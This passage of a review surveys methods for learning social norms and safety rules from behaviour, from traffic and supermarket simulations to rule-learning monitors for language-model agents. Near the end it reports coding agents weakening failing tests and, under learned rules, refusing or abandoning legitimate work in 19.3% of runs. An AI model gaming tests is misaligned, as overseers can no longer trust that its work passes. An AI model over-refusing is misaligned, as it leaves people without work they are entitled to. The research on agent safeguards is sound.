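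These probabilities describe behaviour, and a low one does not indicate a prohibition. In the alliance test, one rule gives a probability of 0.0061 that a player attacks a given city owned by someone outside the player's group. Such attacks are a normal part of the game, but the probability is low because there are far more cities than anyone could attack in a day. The probabilities can also go out of date. A model trained on December data predicted attacks slightly less well in February than in January.

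WOLED learns the rules as well as their weights. It predicts what is happening in each batch of data, compares its predictions with the correct labels, and adds rules that would have prevented its mistakes. It raises the weights of rules that lead to correct predictions and lowers the weights of rules that lead to wrong ones. One dataset consists of 28 videos with 26,419 frames. Under one rule for this dataset, two people start moving together if both are walking, less than 25 pixels apart and facing within 45 degrees of each other.

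This rule has a weight of 1.283, which cannot be a probability. WOLED chooses the interpretation with the highest total weight of satisfied rules, so multiplying every weight by ten would not change its choice. The weights resemble the third meaning, because a heavier rule can override a lighter one. But WOLED sets them according to how well the rules predict. If it learned traffic norms, a norm that drivers often broke could get a low weight even if breaking it was dangerous.

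WOLED comes closest to judging behaviour when it learns to detect suspicious meetings at sea, in which two ships stop or move very slowly close together in open water. The data are ship tracks from the waters around Brest, with about 16 million recorded points from 4,961 vessels. However, Katzouris and colleagues produced the labels with hand-written rules, so WOLED had to recover a known definition of "suspicious" instead of discovering what a community considers unacceptable.

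*Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (2026) learns a traffic norm from compliant drivers, using a logic of obligation and permission instead of a probabilistic logic program. The drivers enter a pedestrian crossing only on green, with no pedestrian within 3 metres and no emergency vehicle present. The model must determine which of two moves is permitted in each of 384 situations, about 81 of which never occur in the recordings. An expert writes one rule to help with these unseen situations.

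The model also assumes that every situation has at least one permitted move. In this logic, something is obligatory if it is true after every permitted move, so if no move were permitted, everything would be obligatory. This assumption would have ruled out the false ban in Baert's experiments that left a car at a red light with no permitted move.

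## What limits the learned norms

All the methods described so far assume that a norm explains the agents' behaviour, which trajectories alone cannot confirm. Most also assume that a norm concerns a single action in a single state. More data or a faster search would not remove either limit.

### Four explanations for the same behaviour

Suppose every driver in a recording stops at a certain red light. They may be following a norm. They may share a strategy, because crossing risks a crash. They may fear a fine. Or their cars may brake automatically, so that they can't cross. The argument that the recording cannot settle the matter has three steps:

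1. Behaviour favours one explanation over another only if the two give that behaviour different probabilities.
2. In a single setting, the norm, the strategy and the fear can all give every trajectory the same probability, and inability can come very close.
3. More recordings from that setting therefore leave the choice to the learner's prior or to its other assumptions.

For example, suppose waiting lowers a driver's utility by 1. Under the first three explanations, crossing lowers it by 5, because of the wrong of breaking the norm, the risk of a crash or the expected fine, respectively. If drivers choose better actions more often, as in constraint inference, a driver stops with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.98 under each explanation. At an empty junction at night there is no risk of a crash, and a driver with no other reason to stop does so with probability 0.27, as in the earlier red-light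 example.

| Probability of stopping | Norm | Strategy | Fear of a fine | Inability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy junction with a camera | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Empty junction with a camera | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Empty junction, no camera | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1 |

Even ten thousand stops at the busy junction would not change the relative odds of the first three explanations. Each stop at the empty junction with a camera multiplies the odds of the norm over the strategy by 3.7, and each stop there without a camera multiplies the odds of the norm over the fear of a fine by the same factor. A single crossing rules out inability, at least for the car that crossed.

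The best reply to the argument is therefore to collect evidence from settings where people lose something by complying or where the incentives have changed. The observer also needs a rough idea of how much the norm matters to people. If drivers consider crossing an empty road a minor wrong, worth only 1, half of them will cross, and an observer who expected 98% to stop may wrongly conclude that there is no norm.

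Sanctions also help separate a norm from a strategy, since nobody fines a driver merely for choosing a poor strategy. They are less useful for separating a norm from a threat. A gang that attacks anyone who enters its street also punishes a behaviour, but the neighbours don't think that entering is wrong. Evidence that uninvolved people disapprove of a violation would be more informative than the punishment itself. Fear of punishment doesn't rule out a norm, however. NormGym defines a norm as a public classification of behaviour backed by sanctions, so a driver who stops only to avoid a fine is still subject to one.

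An observer could separate the explanations more directly by asking drivers whether it would be wrong for someone else to cross if nobody were watching. Their answers may be dishonest or repeat the official rule, so it would be best to compare them with what the drivers do at the empty junction.

Scheutz and Little (2025), in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, learn obligations from demonstrations. They acknowledge that an action their method classifies as obligatory may just be the best one available, and that an action it classifies as forbidden may just be a poor choice. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in testing language models. If several rules fit the demonstrations, it is unclear whether a test measures the intended one.

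### When everyone shares a fault

The agents may all be wrong about what is acceptable, even if an observer correctly identifies what they believe. For example, if every recorded driver parks across a cycle lane, constraint inference cannot produce a rule against this, because its rules prohibit only behaviour that never appears in the expert trajectories.

Scheutz and Little's method could even make parking across the lane a duty, because it treats an action as obligatory if it is the only one observed in a given state. It would also learn that walking out of a supermarket with unpaid food is obligatory if a single thief did so and no honest shopper ever stood at the exit with unpaid food. Scheutz and Little exclude such cases by assuming that all the demonstrators follow the norms.

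Recording people from several places helps if their faults differ. Readable rules also help, because outsiders can object to them. However, readers can notice a false prohibition more easily than a missing one, because a missing rule, such as one protecting cycle lanes, leaves no line in the program for them to question.

### Norms about what happens over time

Walking out of a shop with a bottle of milk is theft unless the shopper has paid. A rule about single state-action pairs can express this only if the state records whether the shopper has paid. The alternative is to write the rule in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until".

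Scheutz and Little tested their method in a simulated supermarket. For the task of fetching a basket, they generated 1,000 demonstrations from an agent trained with Q-learning. The agent lost 1 point of reward for each step and 50 for each norm violation. The method learned a single obligatory action for 278 of the 349 positions where a shopper has a choice. A new agent restricted to the obligatory and permitted actions completed the task almost every time from the start, while an ordinary Q-learning agent needed about 1,500 episodes to do well.

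The comparison leaves out the 2,500 episodes of training that the demonstrating agent had already completed. Most of the 278 obligations are also not norms. The simulator has 12 norms, such as not colliding with other shoppers and not taking someone else's cart, and none of them requires a shopper to go north from a particular square. The demonstrator had learned an efficient route, and the method classified the steps of that route as obligations.

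A second algorithm looks for obligations that do not depend on position. It finds locations that several shoppers all visited and records which facts changed between them. From two trips, one for chicken and one for lettuce, it learned that a shopper must at some point get a basket, put something in it, pay and leave. Paying is the closest to a real norm, but the simulator's norm is conditional and only forbids leaving with food that hasn't been bought. Someone who leaves empty-handed follows that norm but still violates the learned obligation to pay. Adding a few such trips to the data would remove this false obligation, but the algorithm would then learn no obligation to pay at all unless it could learn conditions.

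Scheutz and Little's method also assumes that every action succeeds. If a failed action leaves a shopper in a position that no demonstrator visited, the method treats the position as forbidden and provides no way out of it.

*ILCL* learns formulas about time without templates by alternating between two steps. First, a genetic algorithm searches for a formula that every demonstration satisfies and that as many of the trained agents' trajectories as possible violate. It represents formulas as trees, swaps and mutates their branches, and penalises long formulas. Reinforcement learning then trains a new agent to earn as much reward as possible without violating the formula, and this agent's trajectories help improve the next formula. As in constraint inference, the forbidden examples come from agents that do not know the true constraint, and the method needs to know the reward. If that reward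 is wrong, the method could again learn a ban where there is only a toll.

In one task, agents had to stay away from red regions at all times and from blue regions until they reached a green one. From 20 demonstrations, the method learned a formula that is almost equivalent:

- **True constraint:** (always red distance > 0.2) and (blue distance > 0.25 until green distance < 0.08)
- **Learned constraint:** (always red distance > 0.205, and blue distance > 0.267) until green distance < 0.081

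Apart from the small differences in distance, the learned formula is weaker than the true one in one case, because it allows an agent that starts in the green region to enter a red one. Agents that obeyed the learned formula violated the true one in 1.3% of runs. For a constraint about visiting three regions in order, the rate was 18.5%.

Getting agents to obey the formulas was harder. In a task where a robot gripper must insert a peg into a tilted hole while maintaining contact, agents violated the true constraint in 63.3% of runs at new angles. Among runs that obeyed one of the learned formulas, the rate was only 11.2%, so many of the violations probably came from agents disobeying what the method had learned. Most violations were also slight, and a run counted as a violation if it broke the constraint at any moment. The baselines did worse, with violation rates above 85.9% in new environments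 in all but one case. A real robot arm also inserted the peg at three new angles, after four hours of training for each.

These tasks use constraints the researchers wrote themselves, so they do not test whether the method can tell a norm from a strategy. Deadlines are also awkward to express because the language has no operator for "within 30 steps". The obligation to pay the cleaner would need a step counter in the state or a long chain of "next" operators.

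*Mining Beyond the Bools* (2026) learns more expressive temporal rules from traces that contain numbers and other data types as well as true-or-false facts, but it requires both positive and negative traces. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026), language models labelled individual facts very accurately but were less dependable when judging constraints about time, and no way of wording the constraints reliably improved their accuracy. It would be sensible to have a language model supply the facts and a program check their order.

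### Norms that conflict

When an agent cannot obey every norm, an observer can learn which one it considers more important. *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) gives each norm a weight. The penalty for violating a norm is its weight multiplied by the number of time steps one would have to delete from the trajectory to make it compliant, with later steps counting for less. The algorithm searches for the weights under which the best policy most resembles the observed behaviour.

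They tested it on a 3-by-3 grid. An agent starts in the bottom-left cell and has two norms: always be in the top-left cell, and never be in the cell between the two. The best route depends on how much more the second norm weighs than the first:

| Weight of the second norm relative to the first | Best behaviour |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.82 | go straight through the bad cell |
| 1.82 to 9.5 | go through the centre |
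| 9.5 to 14 | go around the right-hand side |
| Above 14 | avoid the bad cell and ignore the good one |

In each of the four cases, the algorithm learned from ten episodes of ten steps. Its candidate norms also included two false ones, the opposites of the real norms. In the first three cases, the learned weights produced exactly the right policy. In the fourth, the algorithm gave some weight to the false norm of avoiding the good cell, and its policy was wrong in several cells.

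The learned weights could be wrong even when the behaviour matched perfectly. In the first case, both norms had a weight of 0.5, but the algorithm estimated 0.668 and 0.332. Suppose the agent has to choose between breaking the first norm for two steps and breaking the second for three. Ignoring the discount for later steps, the true penalties are 1.0 and 1.5, so it should break the first norm. With the learned weights, they are about 1.3 and 1.0, so it would break the second.

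The best reply to this problem is Kasenberg and Scheutz's suggestion that a learner could pose new moral dilemmas to other agents or people. A question about the two-step and three-step violations would immediately show that the learned weights are wrong. The method's running time also grows exponentially with the number of norms, which they say makes it impractical for real systems. It assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally and that a violation is more serious the longer it lasts, so a brief assault would count as less serious than an hour of illegal parking. They acknowledge that the assumption about duration is probably untrue of real moral norms.

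### The case for ILP as a safety tool

Learned rules can be wrong in all these ways, so it matters how easily people can find and fix the errors. *Safety Properties of Inductive Logic Programming* (Leech, Schoots and Skalse, 2020) compares ILP with deep learning on this point. It calls a system safe if its goals are specified correctly, it pursues them robustly, and people can be assured of both.

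A user can write a requirement in logic and add it to the background knowledge, so that every consistent hypothesis satisfies it. Leech and colleagues note that this guarantee weakens in systems that tolerate noise and can fail in probabilistic ones. They also doubt that anyone could encode human values completely, because people disagree and values depend on context. Learning a norm from examples avoids having to write it out, but still requires the right predicates.

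**Robustness.** Renaming predicates or repeating an example does not change what an ILP system learns, though the order of the examples can change what Metagol learns. Changing the label of one example can alter the result completely. For example, one unnoticed violation led Metagol to learn the program about blue cars and rain. Systems that tolerate noise, such as MaxSynth, have since reduced this problem but not eliminated it.

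**Verification.** A user can check a requirement by adding its negation to the program and seeing whether a contradiction follows. This is NP-hard in general, for logic programs as well as neural networks, but is often easy for learned rules. For example, checking the requirement "waiting at a red light is never forbidden" would have exposed the false ban in Baert's experiments. Testing it only with a silver car on a dry day would not have exposed the blue-car-and-rain program, which forbids waiting only for blue cars or in the rain. The user or the solver has to check the requirement for every kind of car and weather.

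Users can correct a program by adding or removing a clause. For example, they can add the exception for police signals to the red-light norm by hand. Changing one behaviour of a neural network, by contrast, usually means retraining it, with little control over what else changes.

**Readability.** Leech and colleagues cite a study in which 16 participants used ILP programs to apply concepts they could not work out themselves. More complex programs were harder to use. The study is small, and applying a rule correctly is a different skill from noticing that it isn't a norm. A readable program can also describe behaviour poorly, like the warehouse rules that matched less than a third of the agents' actions.

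Leech and colleagues mainly doubted whether ILP could compete with deep learning, which had overtaken it in areas such as chemistry and protein structure, although only about 130 researchers worldwide worked on ILP, compared with about 420 at one deep learning laboratory. They also thought that ILP's advantages applied only where data were already symbolic, and that combining it with neural networks would lose most of them. They proposed using ILP to write specifications for other systems instead. People would provide examples of safe and unsafe behaviour, ILP would turn these into rules, and people would check and edit the rules before another system used them.

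Baert's experiments later followed much of this plan, using learned traffic rules to restrict what reinforcement learning agents could do. Hybrid systems have also become more promising. In *Abductive Logical Rule Induction* (2025), a model that handles text and images generates candidate facts and the general structure of the rules, and an ILP system then derives the rules from corrected facts. People can still inspect the rules and prove properties of them, but any guarantee depends on the facts being correct.

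Researchers still dispute how much a language model's involvement weakens the safety case. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) argues that nobody can formally reason about a safeguard if a language model generates or executes it. This seems too strict for generation, because a solver can check a rule written in a formal language the same way whether a model or a person wrote it. The argument is stronger when the model also decides how to apply the rule.

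### Rules from language-model agents

Language-model agents have also made symbolic data more common. When such an agent runs a command or calls a tool, its software records the action in a structured log, which a program can turn into facts. Several studies from 2026 learn rules from these logs, and at least one uses ILP.

That study, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSpec*, starts with safety rules written by experts and revises them using traces that people have labelled safe or unsafe. ILASP finds predicates that separate the missed violations from the false alarms. The system then turns these predicates into possible edits, tests them on the labelled traces and keeps the best. In one example, the original rule blocks every network call. The system adds an exception for package managers, which download software, and a second rule for an agent that reads credentials and contacts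 an outside host:

```
unsafe(E) :- net_call(E), not is_pkg_mgr(E).
unsafe(E) :- rd_cred(E), ext_host(E).
```

The data consist of 291 traces, 191 from agents that run code and 100 from simulated household robots, with 16 to 24 predicates for each domain. The revised rules reached F1 scores of 0.98 for code and 0.93 for robots, compared with 0.70 and 0.49 for the experts' rules. Ma and colleagues describe these as results on held-out traces, but the robot results cover all 52 unsafe robot traces in the dataset. A safer guide is a separate test in which rules learned from 70% of the tasks scored 0.957 for code and 0.842 for robots on the other 30%.

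The code test may have been too easy, because the safe traces came from a language model that was told to avoid triggering the security predicates. But ILP clearly contributed to the result, since the score on the code traces used for learning fell from 0.98 to 0.20 when a simpler ranking of predicates replaced ILASP. Ten practitioners also rated how easily they could improve the rules at 4.83 out of 5, compared with 2.73 for a language-model classifier.

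Each rule applies to a single event, which again limits the norms that the rules can express. In the example above, the agent reads the credentials and contacts the outside host at different steps, so the second rule as written would not apply to either step. Ma and colleagues say that predicates can include an event's history, but they leave temporal operators to future work.

*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model instead of an ILP system to propose rules that allow or refuse an action. A program rejects any set of rules in which two could give opposite answers for the same event. This prevents contradictions, but an exception to a general ban has to be part of the ban's conditions instead of a separate rule.

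A new rule takes effect only after enough labelled events support it. The system estimates a cautious upper limit on the rule's error rate and compares it with a threshold. With a flat prior and a 95% level, for example, ten supporting events and no contradictions give an upper limit of 24%, and getting below 10% takes 28 such events. This guards against rules based on two or three coincidences, but not against labels that are all wrong in the same way.

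On two benchmarks of agent safety, VEPA's rules scored 0.81 and 0.76 on the events they covered, 0.02 and 0.09 above the best alternative. By the end, they covered about 80% to 89% of new events across three benchmarks. Removing the check that rules are valid and consistent lowered the score by 0.13 in a test that mixed the benchmarks, and removing the evidence requirement lowered it by 0.03. A language model still translates free text into facts, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that their guarantees apply only after this step.

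Two other systems write rules in ordinary language for an agent to read. In *AgentGuard*, Dai and Wang (2026) condensed 461 failures by coding agents into 15 rules, each stating when it applies, what to avoid, any exceptions and what to do instead. One rule tells the agent not to weaken a failing test unless the task requires it. In 300 runs on new tasks with the model Claude Haiku 4.5, the share with abnormal behaviour fell from 69.0% to 26.7%. But the agent refused or abandoned legitimate work in 19.3% of runs, which it had never done without the rules. One reason may be that Dai and Wang used only failures to write the rules. As with Golem, little stops a learner's prohibitions from becoming too broad when it has no examples of permitted behaviour.

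*RIMRULE* (Gao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports 67 rules learned from failures on one tool-use benchmark and 121 on another. The rules raised Llama 3.2's accuracy from 26.5% to 31.1% on the first and from 50.1% to 56.6% on the second. They help an agent do a task competently, for example by breaking a complicated question into steps, and an agent that ignores them gets a wrong answer but wrongs no one. Gao and colleagues also consider purely symbolic rules too brittle for these tasks, which supports the doubt about whether ILP would work outside neat symbolic data. In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025), an agent writes and revises rules after each game, but these rules describe how the game works.

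| System | Learned from | Rules | What applies them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSpec | 291 labelled traces | revised expert rules | a program |
| VEPA | labelled events from three benchmarks | rules that allow or refuse | a program, after a language model extracts the facts |
| AgentGuard | 461 failures | 15 in ordinary language | the agent itself |
| RIMRULE | failures on two benchmarks | 67 and 121 | the agent itself |

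All four systems need someone to mark the bad traces or answers first, so none has to infer a norm from good behaviour alone. Researchers could also try constraint inference here by comparing logs from the same model with and without its instructions about acceptable behaviour, much like the comparison proposed for trained agents. People would still have to separate violations from harmless differences before an ILP system treated any action as forbidden.
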